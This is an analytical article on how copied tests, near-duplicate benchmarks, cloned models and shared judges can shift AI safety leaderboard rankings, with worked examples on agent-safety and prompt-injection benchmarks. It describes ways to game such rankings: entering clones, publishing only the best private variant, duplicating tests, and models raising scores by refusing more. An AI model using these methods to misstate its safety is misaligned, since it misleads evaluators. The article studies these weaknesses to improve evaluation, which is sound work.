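Copying a test is equivalent to giving it more weight. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, by Khalaf, Calmon and colleagues, shows how sensitive maximal lotteries can be to weights. In its example, English-speaking users prefer Model 1 to both other models, while Spanish-speaking users' preferences form a cycle. Model 1 gets a probability of 1 if English speakers have slightly more than half the weight. If they have slightly less than half, Model 1 and Model 3 get about 0.5 each.

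In Tideman's paper, the property closest to a rule about copied voters is *homogeneity*, which requires that repeating the whole set of votes any number of times doesn't change the winner. All the voting rules Tideman examined have this property, so copying every test once doesn't change which model wins under them. Homogeneity doesn't apply when someone copies only some of the tests.

Lanctot and colleagues chose not to require that rankings stay the same when a test is repeated. They consider this requirement too restrictive, partly because it would prevent an evaluator from repeating a test to give it more weight. A leaderboard that adopts one of their clone-proof rules is therefore protected against extra models but not against extra tests.

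### Model clones in chat arenas

The best evidence that developers gain from multiple versions of a model comes from chat arenas, where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The largest is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena. It has no fixed set of tests, so each new model collects its own votes.

Arena calculates scores with the *Bradley-Terry model*, which gives each AI model a quality r and assumes that

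probability that A beats B = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

Clones can distort such scores when the assumption is wrong. Lanctot and colleagues give an example using Elo, a closely related rating system. A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52%, and A beats C 90%. With ten copies of B in the pool, Elo predicts that A will beat C only 63% of the time.

Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, prove that cloning a model can benefit its developer even when the assumption holds exactly. An extra copy draws its own votes, so it may by chance score higher than the original. It also adds a competitor for every model, which can help or hurt the developer's chances.

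Their theorem applies when a model has a real chance of coming first on a leaderboard its developer cares about, such as one for open-weight models, and the developer also has a real chance of losing. If the arena has enough models and enough votes per pair, the lottery effect outweighs the competitor effect, and adding one more copy of the model raises the developer's expected benefit. In the simplest case, ten developers each enter one equally good model, and each has a 10% chance of winning. If one developer enters five copies of its model instead of one, it has five of the 14 entries, and its chance rises to 5/14, or about 36%.

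Hays and colleagues estimated the gains in practice by simulating new votes, taking Arena's published scores from January 1, 2026 as the models' true qualities. In the simulation, adding a single clone raised some models by seven or more places. Gains were larger in categories with 30 or fewer votes per pair, such as coding, and for models whose scores were close to many others'. The models were closely matched at the time, with the top model beating the twentieth in only 58% of comparisons. The simulation doesn't show that any developer used clones this way.

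In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found 27 private variants from Meta in the arena shortly before Meta released Llama 4, and ten from Google between January and March 2025. The arena let some developers test variants privately and publish only the best score. Hays and colleagues' analysis does not include this selection effect, because they assume that every submitted model appears on the leaderboard.

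Singh and colleagues also entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model made by Cohere, where several of the researchers work. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. The scores' margins of error were about 20 points, so chance could explain the gap. A developer exploits such chance differences by publishing only the higher score. Two different versions of a larger Aya model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The researchers recommend that the arena publish every score permanently and limit each developer to a small number of private variants, such as three at a time.

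Hays and colleagues propose a different remedy, called You-Rank-We-Rank. Each developer ranks its own models, and the arena then caps each model's score at the lowest score among the models its developer ranked above it. If Cohere had entered the two identical copies under this system and ranked the one that scored 1052 first, the other would have dropped from 1069 to 1052. Cohere could have kept the 1069 only by guessing in advance which copy would happen to score higher, so entering a second copy would have been no better than entering one.

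The arena doesn't need to detect clones for this to work. The protection is approximate, and the most a developer can gain shrinks in proportion to 1/√s, where s is the number of votes per pair. If developers rank their models correctly, the adjustment never increases the largest error in the scores. But a developer with a strong closed model and a slightly weaker open one might rank the open one first, so that an unlucky score for the closed model can't lower the open model's score on the open-weight leaderboard. One variant reduces the damage from incorrect rankings by adjusting scores only when their confidence intervals overlap.

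A safety leaderboard with fixed tests is less vulnerable to copied models, but not immune. If a model's answers vary between runs, a developer who enters several copies and counts only the best result benefits from luck, even when the leaderboard uses a plain mean.

### Irrelevant alternatives and Arrow's theorem

Arrow's *independence of irrelevant alternatives* requires that the order of A and B not depend on which other models are present. Ranked pairs violates this condition, although it satisfies independence of clones, which covers only the addition of copies. In the eleven-test suite above, ranked pairs places B first and A last, even though A is safer than B on six of the tests. If C is removed, A moves ahead of B.

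Zhang and Hardt's nine-test example shows how the mean win rate fails Arrow's condition. Models A and B are tied at ten wins each, and C has seven. Adding a fourth model raises B to 19 wins and A to 16. The fourth model ranks directly below B on all nine tests, so it is a clone of B, and the example is another case of the Borda failure.

They then measured how much adding models changes the rankings on real benchmarks that use mean win rate. For each of eleven benchmarks, they took the top fifth of the models and searched the rest for the additions that would most change the order of that top group. In more than half of the benchmarks, some model moved by at least half the length of the list.

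Zhang and Hardt found that benchmarks whose tests disagreed more about the models also had less stable rankings, with a correlation of .61 between disagreement and instability. For benchmarks that rank by mean score, they measured instability by adding random errors to the tests' answer keys, which narrows the spread of scores, and found a correlation of .96. At one extreme of their comparison is an artificial benchmark made of one test copied 100 times, which is perfectly stable and has no diversity. A stable ranking is therefore weak evidence of a good suite, because near-duplicate tests can also produce one.

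Arrow's theorem requires a rule to work for every possible pattern of results. Gordienko and colleagues argue in *Beyond Arrow* that this isn't necessary, because real results often have more structure. They give three conditions under which pairwise majority produces a consistent ranking that meets Arrow's other requirements. Any one of them is enough, though the first two also need an odd number of voters.

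- **Single-peaked:** the models fit on a line, for example from small to large, and each voter has a favourite point on it and likes models less the further they are from that point.
- **Group-separable:** any set of models contains a smaller group that every voter places entirely above or entirely below the rest.
- **Near-consensus:** any two voters disagree about at most one pair of models.

The researchers checked these conditions on the same 57 exam subjects in which they had found cycles, again treating measures such as accuracy and speed as voters. At least one condition held for all 57 subjects in 46.5% of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures they used. Pairwise majority gave a consistent ranking in about 94% of individual cases, compared with 67% for random rankings.

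Much of this structure came from near-duplicates. Majority rankings were consistent in every case with three measures of accuracy that differ only in how strictly they match answers, but in only 81% of cases with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency. In OpenML, another collection of datasets, only four of 80 datasets met any of the conditions, although 40 had a consistent majority ranking.

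Repeated tests can change the ranking even when the conditions hold. On questions about human ageing, GPT-4-0613 beat both GPT-4-1106 and GPT-3.5 by two measures to one, and the results were single-peaked. GPT-3.5 was the fastest, so if speed were included three times instead of once, it would beat both other models, and the results would still be single-peaked.

### Merging two sets of tests

Population consistency requires that if the same model wins on two sets of tests, it also wins on the combined set. The Borda count satisfies this because points from the two sets add up. Most Condorcet-consistent rules don't, and Lanctot and colleagues cite a proof that no rule can be both Condorcet-consistent and population-consistent unless it uses probabilities.

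Ranked pairs can rank one model safest in each of two test suites and a different model safest when the suites are combined. Suppose that one suite has 11 tests, of which five rank the models A, B, C from safest to least safe, four rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, A, B. Another has 16 tests, of which six rank them A, C, B, five rank them C, B, A, and five rank them B, A, C. Ranked pairs puts A first in each suite, but it puts B first in the combined 27 tests, because B ranks above A in 14 of them and above C in 14.

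| Suite | Margin of A over B | Margin of B over C | Margin of A over C | Winner under ranked pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 tests | 3 | 7 | −1 | A |
| 16 tests | −4 | −6 | 6 | A |
| All 27 tests | −1 | 1 | 5 | B |

Model A wins on each suite separately, but model B beats both rivals when the suites are merged. A developer could truthfully report that its model ranked safest on a set of jailbreak tests and on a set of agent tests, and still lose first place on a leaderboard that combined them. Maximal lotteries also choose B on the merged suite. This doesn't violate population consistency, because that axiom applies only when both suites produce the same lottery, and here they give the models different probabilities.

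Population consistency offers some protection against copied tests, because adding a copy is equivalent to merging the suite with a suite of one test. If model A wins on both the suite and the copied test, a population-consistent rule must keep A first. But the axiom doesn't constrain the result when the copied test has a different winner, and someone who wanted to displace A would copy a test like that.

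## How repeated tests move means, medians and majority votes

The number of copies of a test needed to change the winner depends on the ranking rule. A model's *copies needed* is the smallest number of added copies of a test that puts that model first. The calculations below use the five-model matrix from Li and colleagues and assume that each copy gives the same scores as the original.

### The mean

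All the models take the same number of tests, so ranking them by mean gives the same order as ranking them by the sum of their unsafe rates. Suppose model A leads model B, whose sum is higher by G. On test t, however, B's unsafe rate is lower than A's by d. Each added copy of t reduces the gap by d, so k copies reduce it to G − kd. B overtakes A when

k > G / d

If d is zero or negative, B can't overtake A no matter how many copies are added. If the added tests are near-duplicates instead of exact copies, B overtakes A when the differences on those tests sum to more than G.

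Qwen 3.5 Plus has a sum of .90 and Claude Opus 4.6 has 1.18, so the gap between them, G, is .28. On ODCV-Bench their rates are .36 and .12, so each added copy of that test shifts the gap by d = .24 in Claude Opus 4.6's favor. G/d is about 1.17, so one added copy leaves Qwen 3.5 Plus ahead, but two put Claude Opus 4.6 ahead.

| Sum of unsafe rates | Four tests | One added copy of ODCV-Bench | Two added copies of ODCV-Bench | Ten added copies of AgentDojo |
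|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | .90 | 1.26 | 1.62 | 5.90 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | .94 | 1.27 | 1.60 | 6.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.18 | 1.30 | 1.42 | 11.18 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.28 | 1.52 | 1.76 | 11.28 |
| Grok 4.20 | 1.83 | 2.50 | 3.17 | 5.83 |

The two copies raise ODCV-Bench's share of the total weight from a quarter to a half.

To rank first, a model needs enough added copies of a test to pass every rival. Grok 4.20 passes GPT-5.4 with one added copy of AgentDojo, Claude Opus 4.6 with two, GPT-OSS-20B with six and Qwen 3.5 Plus with ten. With ten copies added, AgentDojo makes up 11 of the 14 columns, and Grok 4.20 ranks first even though it has the highest unsafe rate on the other three tests.

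Changing the order takes more copies in a larger suite, because G equals the number of tests times the difference in means. The means of Qwen 3.5 Plus and Claude Opus 4.6 differ by .07. With the same difference in a suite of 40 tests, G would be 2.8, and changing the order would take 12 copies of ODCV-Bench. Gordienko and colleagues derive a similar condition for developers who train a model on the test data. The gains in score must total at least the number of tests times the difference in means.

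Copying a single test can't put GPT-OSS-20B or GPT-5.4 first, however many copies are added, but copying two tests can. With two added copies of AgentDojo and five of ODCV-Bench, GPT-OSS-20B has the lowest sum, 3.69, compared with 3.70 for Qwen 3.5 Plus. With 30 added copies of AgentHarm and four of ODCV-Bench, GPT-5.4 comes first with 3.44, compared with 3.46 for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4's win would depend on counting the single AgentHarm case that separates the two models 31 times. Someone free to copy any test could therefore put any of the five models first.

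### Mean win rate

The formula for copies needed also works here if a model earns one point for each win over a rival on a test and half a point for each tie. G is then A's lead in points, and d is how many more points B earns than A on each copy.

| Points | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench | Total | With one ODCV-Bench copy | With two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 3.5 | 3 | 2.5 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
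| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | .5 | 2.5 | 3 | 9.5 | 12.5 | 15.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.5 | .5 | 2.5 | 4 | 8.5 | 12.5 | 16.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 2 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Adding one copy of ODCV-Bench moves Qwen 3.5 Plus from first place to third, behind GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which tie for first. Adding a second copy puts Claude Opus 4.6 alone in first place. Seven copies of AgentDojo are enough to put Grok 4.20 first, compared with ten under the mean.

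The size of the gap on the copied test makes no difference here. If Claude Opus 4.6 had a rate of .23 on ODCV-Bench instead of .12, it would still be the safest model on that test, and two copies would still rank it first overall. Under the mean, it would need four copies to rank first at that rate.

Adding models to a leaderboard can give a copied test a larger effect on the ranking, because the effect depends on how many other models rank between the two being compared. Claude Opus 4.6 earns three more points than Qwen 3.5 Plus on each copy of ODCV-Bench because GPT-5.4 and GPT-OSS-20B both rank between them. If those two models weren't on the leaderboard, one copy would only bring Claude Opus 4.6 level with Qwen 3.5 Plus.

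### The median

Under the median, two added copies of AgentDojo move Grok 4.20 from last place to first.

| Model | Unsafe rates with two added copies of AgentDojo | Median before | Median after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | .02, .40, .40, .40, .67, .74 | .535 | .40 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | .00, .04, .36, .50, .50, .50 | .20 | .43 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | .00, .06, .33, .55, .55, .55 | .195 | .44 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | .00, .06, .12, 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | .09 | .56 |
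| GPT-5.4 | .00, .04, .24, 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | .14 | .62 |

The median limits the influence of one unusual score, but it offers little protection when copied tests repeat that score, for example in three of six scores. Once a test and its copies make up more than half of the suite, the median equals the score on that test. Adding m − 1 copies of one test to a suite of m different tests is always enough to reach this majority.

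Copying a test on which the leading models are tied can also change which model ranks first by median. Claude Opus 4.6, Qwen 3.5 Plus, GPT-5.4 and GPT-OSS-20B all score .00 on InjecAgent. Adding one copy of that test gives each model five scores, and the median for these four becomes their AgentHarm score. Qwen 3.5 Plus and GPT-5.4 then share first place with .04, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-OSS-20B have .06. The lead changes because of a difference of one case in 50 on AgentHarm, even though the copied test was InjecAgent.

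### Pairwise majority

Under pairwise majority, each added copy of a test shifts the margin between two models by one towards the model that is safer on that test. If A leads B by M tests, B needs M + 1 added copies of a test on which B is safer to overtake A, however small the difference in their scores.

| Margin | Four tests | One added copy | Two added copies | Three added copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
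| Claude Opus 4.6 over Qwen 3.5 Plus, copying ODCV-Bench | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 over GPT-5.4, copying ODCV-Bench | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 over GPT-OSS-20B, copying ODCV-Bench | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 over Grok 4.20, copying ODCV-Bench | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Grok 4.20 over each of the other four, copying AgentDojo | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

Adding one copy of ODCV-Bench leaves Claude Opus 4.6 as the only unbeaten model, and with two added copies, Claude beats every other model. Adding one copy of AgentDojo instead breaks the tie between Qwen 3.5 Plus and GPT-5.4, so Qwen 3.5 Plus beats every other model. With three added copies of AgentDojo, Grok 4.20 beats every other model.

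As with the median, a model that is strictly the safest on one test will always rank first after m − 1 copies of that test are added. With the mean, no number of copies is enough in every case, because a small advantage on the copied test may have to make up for large disadvantages on other tests.

| Rule | First on the four tests | Copies of ODCV-Bench that put Claude Opus 4.6 first | Copies of AgentDojo that put Grok 4.20 first |
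|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Qwen 3.5 Plus | 2 | 10 |
| Mean win rate | Qwen 3.5 Plus | 2 | 7 |
| Median | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 2 |
| Pairwise majority | Qwen 3.5 Plus and GPT-5.4 | 2 | 3 |
| Worst case | Qwen 3.5 Plus | Never | Never |

Splitting one test into several columns can add near-copies to a leaderboard without any new testing. Listing AgentDojo's five workspaces separately, for example, would in effect add four near-copies. Li and colleagues found that four of the workspaces ranked the models similarly, with a Kendall's tau-b of .76 to .92 between pairs. Only five models completed the fifth workspace, too few for a reliable comparison. If every workspace gave each model its overall AgentDojo rate, splitting the column would put Grok 4.20 first under the median and pairwise majority, while Qwen 3.5 Plus would stay first under the mean and the mean win rate.

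### Worst case

A worst-case ranking uses only each model's highest score, so exact copies of a test can't affect it. Near-copies can, because their results differ slightly and one may be higher than the model's previous highest score.

If a model's true unsafe rate is .30 and each near-copy uses 50 fresh prompts, the standard error of one test is √(.30 × .70 / 50), or about .065. The expected highest score is .30 with one test, about .34 with two, .375 with five and .40 with ten. Judged by its highest score, the model appears less safe with each added near-copy, although its behaviour is the same.

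The increase is largest for models whose worst risk is the one the near-copies measure. Suppose model A has a true rate of .30 on prompt injection, model B has .35 on harmful requests, and both have rates near zero on everything else. A ranks as safer about 70% of the time with one 50-prompt test of each risk, but only about 38% of the time with five near-copies of the prompt injection test.

Research on fairness has found a similar effect. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) shows that sampling noise inflates common measures of how much a model's performance differs between groups of people. The inflation is largest when some groups are small, and it can make performance look unequal when it is identical.

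Some safety tools apply a worst-case rule to individual test items. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) presents a dashboard for evidence under the EU AI Act's Code of Practice, with a choice between mean and worst-case scoring. The worst-case option takes each item's lowest safety score across several test conditions, then averages these minima. An extra condition can lower an item's score but never raise it. If a model acted safely 90% of the time, independently in each condition, and each result scored 1 for safe or 0 for unsafe, the average would be .90 with one condition, .73 with three and .59 with five. More items would make these averages more precise but wouldn't remove the downward shift.

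A worst-case ranking is also very sensitive to a single harsh test. AgentDojo determines the worst-case score of every model in the matrix except Grok 4.20. Without it, Claude Opus 4.6 would rank first with a score of .12 instead of sharing last place. A test may be harsh only because its scorer is strict. A test scored as strictly as ForbiddenQuestions would set the worst-case score of almost every model, so small differences on that test could decide the ranking.

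### When copies can't change the winner

If one model is at least as safe as every rival on every test, adding exact copies of tests can't displace it under any of the five rules, although it may have to share first place. The matrix has no such model. Grok 4.20 is safest on AgentDojo and Claude Opus 4.6 is safest on ODCV-Bench, so copying either test can take first place from Qwen 3.5 Plus.

Under the mean, the mean win rate and pairwise majority, copying a test keeps the current leader first if the leader is at least as safe as every rival on that test. For example, Qwen 3.5 Plus stays first under the mean however many times AgentHarm is copied. Under the median, copying such a test can displace the leader, as the InjecAgent example showed.

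Near-duplicate tests rarely change which model ranks safest when all the tests in a suite agree. They can change the result when several similar tests outweigh a different one that disagrees with them. Even then, the leader may be too far ahead for a few copies to close the gap.

### Abilities that count twice

Some published safety scores include near-duplicate components. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) combines four sub-scores into one safety score for each of twelve models. Two of the sub-scores have a correlation of .996, and the paper acknowledges that the combined score counts attack success rate twice. It presents the score only as a description of each model's profile.

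*A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy* (Navasardyan and Davtyan, 2026) measures how much such double counting affects a ranking. It uses scores for 51 models on 12 benchmarks of physical AI, which covers models that reason about space and objects for uses such as robotics. Two of the benchmarks, RefSpatial-Bench and Where2Place, test whether a model can point to the right place in an image, so pointing gets 2/12 of the weight in a plain average, while reasoning about space in videos gets 1/12.

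The two pointing benchmarks had a rank correlation of .86. EmbSpatial and CV-Bench, which both ask about spatial relations in a single image, had a correlation of .88. Navasardyan and Davtyan replaced each pair with the average of its two columns, leaving ten columns, and ranked the models again. Of the 51 models, 22 moved by three or more places. MiMo-Embodied-7B fell nine places and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 fell eight, while GPT-4o rose nine and Claude Sonnet 4 rose eight. The models that rose were relatively weak at pointing.

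General ability doesn't explain the overlap within these pairs. After the researchers adjusted for performance on nine general benchmarks, the correlations were still .80 for the pointing pair and .78 for the other.

The two pointing benchmarks may have had more than a 2/12 share of the influence on the original ranking. Their scores had standard deviations of 18 and 20 points, compared with 6 to 13 on the other ten. If the average used raw scores, as the paper's description implies, each pointing benchmark would move the ranking further than each of the others, because d in the formula for the mean is larger.

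The audit doesn't establish which ranking is right, and Navasardyan and Davtyan don't claim that the new one is. They stress that merging the pairs is itself a choice. The score matrix was also missing 48 of its 612 scores, so the models didn't all have results on the same tests.

### How much evidence overlapping tests provide

Even when near-duplicate tests leave the ranking unchanged, they can make it look more certain than it is. Five tests that agree provide little more evidence than one if they share the same errors.

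The *effective number of tests* is the number of independent tests that would give an equally precise average. If n tests have errors of equal size, and every pair of errors has the same correlation r,

effective number of tests = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The formula follows from the variance of an average. Averaging n tests with independent errors divides the variance by n. If the errors are correlated, the variance of the average is 1 + (n − 1) × r times as large, because shared errors don't cancel out.

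Five tests with a correlation of .9 count as about 1.09 independent tests (5/4.6). If each test has a standard error of .10, treating them as independent gives their average a standard error of .045, but the true figure is .096. A lead of .10 between two models could then look convincing even though it is well within the range of chance.

Adding more tests of the same kind barely helps, because the effective number of tests cannot exceed 1/r, which is 1.11 when r = .9. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed more generally that a set of dependent sources provides as much information as a smaller number of independent ones, and that the value of each further source can fall rapidly.

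For example, Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked a panel of nine AI models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of .39, so the nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones. The formula behind this figure assumes that every pair of judges is equally correlated, but a second method without that assumption gave almost the same result. The first five judges supplied about 2.0 of the 2.2 votes, and the other four added only .2. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

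Ignoring the errors that judges share can change a conclusion. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) studied ten judges whose errors had an average correlation of .21, making them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The researchers repeatedly drew samples of 100 pairs of answers and tested whether one side was significantly better. In 28% of the samples for one category of questions, the difference was significant only if they treated every vote as independent. The same happened in 22% of the samples for factual questions, but in at most 2% for mathematics and for following precise instructions.

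More accurate judges don't necessarily provide more independent evidence. Three frontier models from different companies were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of .56, so the three counted as about 1.4 independent judges. Adding five weaker open-weight judges to a panel of six frontier models raised its effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. The larger panel was also slightly more accurate, although the three frontier models from different companies were more accurate on their own than either panel.

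The formula is harder to apply to safety tests because r should be the correlation between the tests' errors. Kohli could measure errors by comparing each judge's answers with people's, but a safety leaderboard has no independent record of how safe each model is. The correlation between the tests' scores is easy to calculate, but it mixes shared errors with real differences between models. Two accurate tests of the same risk should have highly correlated scores even if their errors are unrelated.

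The 12 physical-AI benchmarks had an average rank correlation of .49, which would make them worth about 1.9 independent benchmarks. But adjusting for general ability roughly halved that correlation. If the suite should measure differences in general ability, the figure of 1.9 understates the strength of the evidence.

Low correlations between scores don't rule out shared errors. Several safety tests may use different prompts but rely on the same judge model. If that judge scores one model's style of answer too leniently, the error will raise that model's rank on all of these tests.

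## How far safety rankings depend on which tests are included

Adding copies of a test can change which model ranks safest only if the tests rank models differently, and safety tests often do. But some pairs of safety tests give such similar results that they would act as copies of each other.

### Four agent tests with unrelated rankings

The five-model example left out seven of the models that Li and colleagues tested. These are their unsafe rates:

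| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | .06 | 1.00 | .00 | .45 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | .10 | .50 | .00 | .39 |
| Minimax M2.7 | .12 | .89 | .00 | .35 |
| GLM-5.1 | .12 | .97 | .00 | .25 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | .16 | .76 | .00 | .36 |
| Kimi K2.5 | .20 | .97 | .00 | .30 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | – | .92 | .42 | .16 |

Llama 4 Maverick could not finish AgentHarm because of API usage limits. It has by far the highest unsafe rate on InjecAgent but the second-lowest on ODCV-Bench. Gemini 3.1 Pro matches Claude Opus 4.6 on the first three tests, but its ODCV-Bench rate is 0.45, compared with 0.12 for Claude. Among all twelve models, Grok 4.20 still has the highest rate on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench and the lowest on AgentDojo.

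Li and colleagues measured overall agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all tests give the same ranking and averages .25 for four unrelated rankings. Across the 11 models with complete results, W was .10 (p = .94), so unrelated rankings would agree at least this much about 94% of the time. Ties lower W unless the formula corrects for them. With the standard correction, the published scores give about .19 (p ≈ .67), which is still no evidence of agreement. With so few models and tests, however, moderate agreement is still possible.

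Only one of the six pairs of tests came close to a clear relationship, and it was negative. Models that resisted injected instructions on AgentDojo tended to break more constraints on ODCV-Bench (tau-b = −.53, p = .016). The correlation is not significant after correcting for the six comparisons.

Two of the tests hardly separate the models, which also keeps agreement low. Ten of the 11 models score .00 on InjecAgent, even though Li and colleagues chose its harder attack setting. On AgentHarm, ten of the 11 score between .04 and .20. The 95% interval for a score of .20 (.11 to .33) overlaps the interval for .04, so only Grok 4.20 clearly differs from the rest. GPT-5.4 judged itself on AgentHarm, whereas ODCV-Bench uses four judges and excludes each judge's verdicts on models from its own family.

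However, chance can't explain the largest reversals. On ODCV-Bench, the intervals for Gemini 3.1 Pro (.35 to .56) and Claude Opus 4.6 (.06 to .20) don't overlap. Any rule for combining these tests therefore has to resolve real disagreements in the scores.

### Tests that would act as near-duplicates

Agreement was much higher among four of AgentDojo's workspaces, which would be near-duplicates if a leaderboard listed them separately. Listing them separately would also make the whole suite look more consistent. If each of the four gave the overall AgentDojo ranking, replacing the AgentDojo column with them would raise the tie-corrected W from .19 to .23 and lower the p-value from about .67 to about .09. Agreement across the suite would then seem close to significant, although the only change would be the addition of three copies of one test.

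Tests from different developers can also be near-duplicates. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) compared eight safety benchmarks on 134 models. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates a model's underlying tendency from which questions it passes and how hard they are. The estimates from HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both test whether models refuse harmful requests, correlated at .89.

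Both had correlations between −.67 and −.77 with OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether models answer harmless requests that look harmful. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to how strict models were about refusing requests. One factor explained 47% of the variation between models, and three factors explained 77%.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that a model can raise its average on such tests by refusing more requests of every kind. Suppose its scores improve by .10 on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and a similar test called AHB, worsen by .10 on OR-Bench-Hard, and stay the same on the other four. Its mean improves by (.30 − .10)/8 = .025, so it may move up the ranking just by exchanging one kind of error for another. If two copies of OR-Bench-Hard were added, the losses would cancel out the gains.

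Parts of a test can be near-duplicates too. On refusal strictness, random sets of 25 questions gave nearly the same ranking of the models as the full set, with a correlation of .90. A leaderboard that split a long refusal test into several columns would therefore mostly repeat one ranking.

These correlations may be higher than they would be on a leaderboard of frontier models, because the 134 models range from about one billion to one trillion parameters. They are a far more varied group than the twelve in the agent comparison.

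### What a suite of every agent benchmark would overweight

Researchers have written more tests for some risks than for others, so a leaderboard that included every available test to avoid choosing among them would still cover the risks unevenly. Li and colleagues catalogued 40 agent-safety benchmarks published between 2023 and early 2026 and recorded the main risks each covers.

| Main risk | Benchmarks |
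|---|---|
| Interaction between several agents | 9 |
| Memory and stored state | 7 |
| Autonomy and loss of control | 6 |
| Privacy | 6 |
| Prompt injection | 5 |
| Misuse of tools by mistake | 5 |
| Harmful tasks requested by a user | 4 |
| Misaligned goals | 4 |
| Harm to the agent's surroundings | 3 |
| Robustness | 0 |

The numbers add up to 49 because some of the 40 benchmarks have more than one main risk. If all 40 had equal weight, benchmarks of multi-agent risks would make up 22.5% of the total and benchmarks of harmful user requests 10%. Multi-agent risks would then count more than twice as much as direct misuse, even though nobody had decided they should. None of the benchmarks focuses on robustness, which includes whether an agent behaves equally safely when someone rewords a request.

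These benchmarks can share a subject without being near-duplicates. The nine multi-agent ones cover risks as different as financial fraud, secret collusion and leaks of private information, and Li and colleagues didn't run them on a common set of models. The six devoted to memory look more alike. In all of them, the threat comes from material in the agent's environment, the agent works in a sandbox, and it is scored on whether it takes particular unsafe actions. Li and colleagues recommend that researchers agree on a common suite of eight to ten benchmarks that together cover every risk.

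### When tests share a scorer

Khan and Hadfield-Menell's crossed comparison of prompts and scorers gives some idea of how much a shared scorer matters. Every scorer rated the same answers, so differences between their ratings couldn't come from the models.

Models' unsafe rates varied more across scorers (median standard deviation .155) than across prompt sets (.099). Only eight of the 13 models showed this pattern (p = .05), so Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the result suggestive. Unsafe rates can also change without changing the ranking.

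The ranking changed mostly in the middle. Across all combinations of prompts and scorers except those with the very strict ForbiddenQuestions scorer, Gemma-2-9B was among the three safest models. Two models that developers had altered to stop them refusing were always among the four least safe. WiroAI-Finance, a model fine-tuned for finance, ranged over nine places, and two other specialised models ranged over six.

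A leaderboard of commercial models would probably not include models altered in this way. Its models may have closer scores, like the middle group in this study, so the choice of tests could affect their order more.

For six of the ten harms that Khan and Hadfield-Menell compared, a benchmark's results correlated more strongly with its own results for other harms than with other benchmarks' results for the same harm. Besides privacy, the gap was widest for hate, harassment and violence (.39 between benchmarks and .72 within them) and political campaigning (.37 and .76). For fraud, adult content, physical harm and economic harm, the correlation between benchmarks was higher, but by less than .03.

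Two tests that share a scorer may be partial duplicates, even if they cover different harms. Three of the five benchmarks use GPT-4o-mini as their judge, although with different instructions. The study can't show how much overlap the shared judge causes, because it didn't vary the judge model and its instructions separately.

A shared scorer might also explain why AdvBench grouped with Health-ORSC, a health benchmark, in the comparison of eight benchmarks. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that the two belonged to one factor, which they named "contextual harm". HarmBench belonged to a different factor, even though it tests refusal of harmful requests, as AdvBench does. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only two of the eight that score answers by matching strings of text. This could account for some of their correlation of .58, but the study didn't vary the scorers.

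### Ambiguous verdicts

A ranking can depend on how the leaderboard handles ambiguous verdicts, even when the answers and the judge stay the same. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Shaik, Li and Luo (2026) ran five test suites on 26 small models with 124 million to four billion parameters. On several suites, the judge gives 1 for a safe answer, 0 for a harmful one and 0.5 for an ambiguous one. The researchers recalculated the rankings with ambiguous answers counted as safe, harmful or something in between, and again with those answers left out.

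In a comparison of 16 models, 55% of the verdicts on HarmBench were ambiguous, and a model's rank varied by an average of 7.44 places between the different treatments. On Simple Safety Tests, a set of short and obviously unsafe requests, 6% were ambiguous and ranks varied by an average of 0.75 places. With a different judge, the average variation was 4.50 places on HarmBench and 1.19 on Simple Safety Tests.

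Two models show how large the effect can be. The table gives their results on HarmBench:

| Model | Harmful | Ambiguous | Safe | Unsafe rate if ambiguous counts as safe | Unsafe rate if ambiguous counts as harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-1.5B | .03 | .92 | .05 | .03 | .95 |
| Qwen 2.5-1.5B | .13 | .10 | .77 | .13 | .23 |

DeepSeek's model ranks as safer if ambiguous answers count as safe, and as far less safe if they count as harmful.

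Shaik and colleagues argue that ambiguous verdicts partly reflect a model's ability, a problem related to safetywashing. These verdicts were more common when answers were less fluent or strayed from the prompt, and less common in models trained to follow instructions. A model gets half a point for each nonsensical answer, even though such answers don't show that it is safe.

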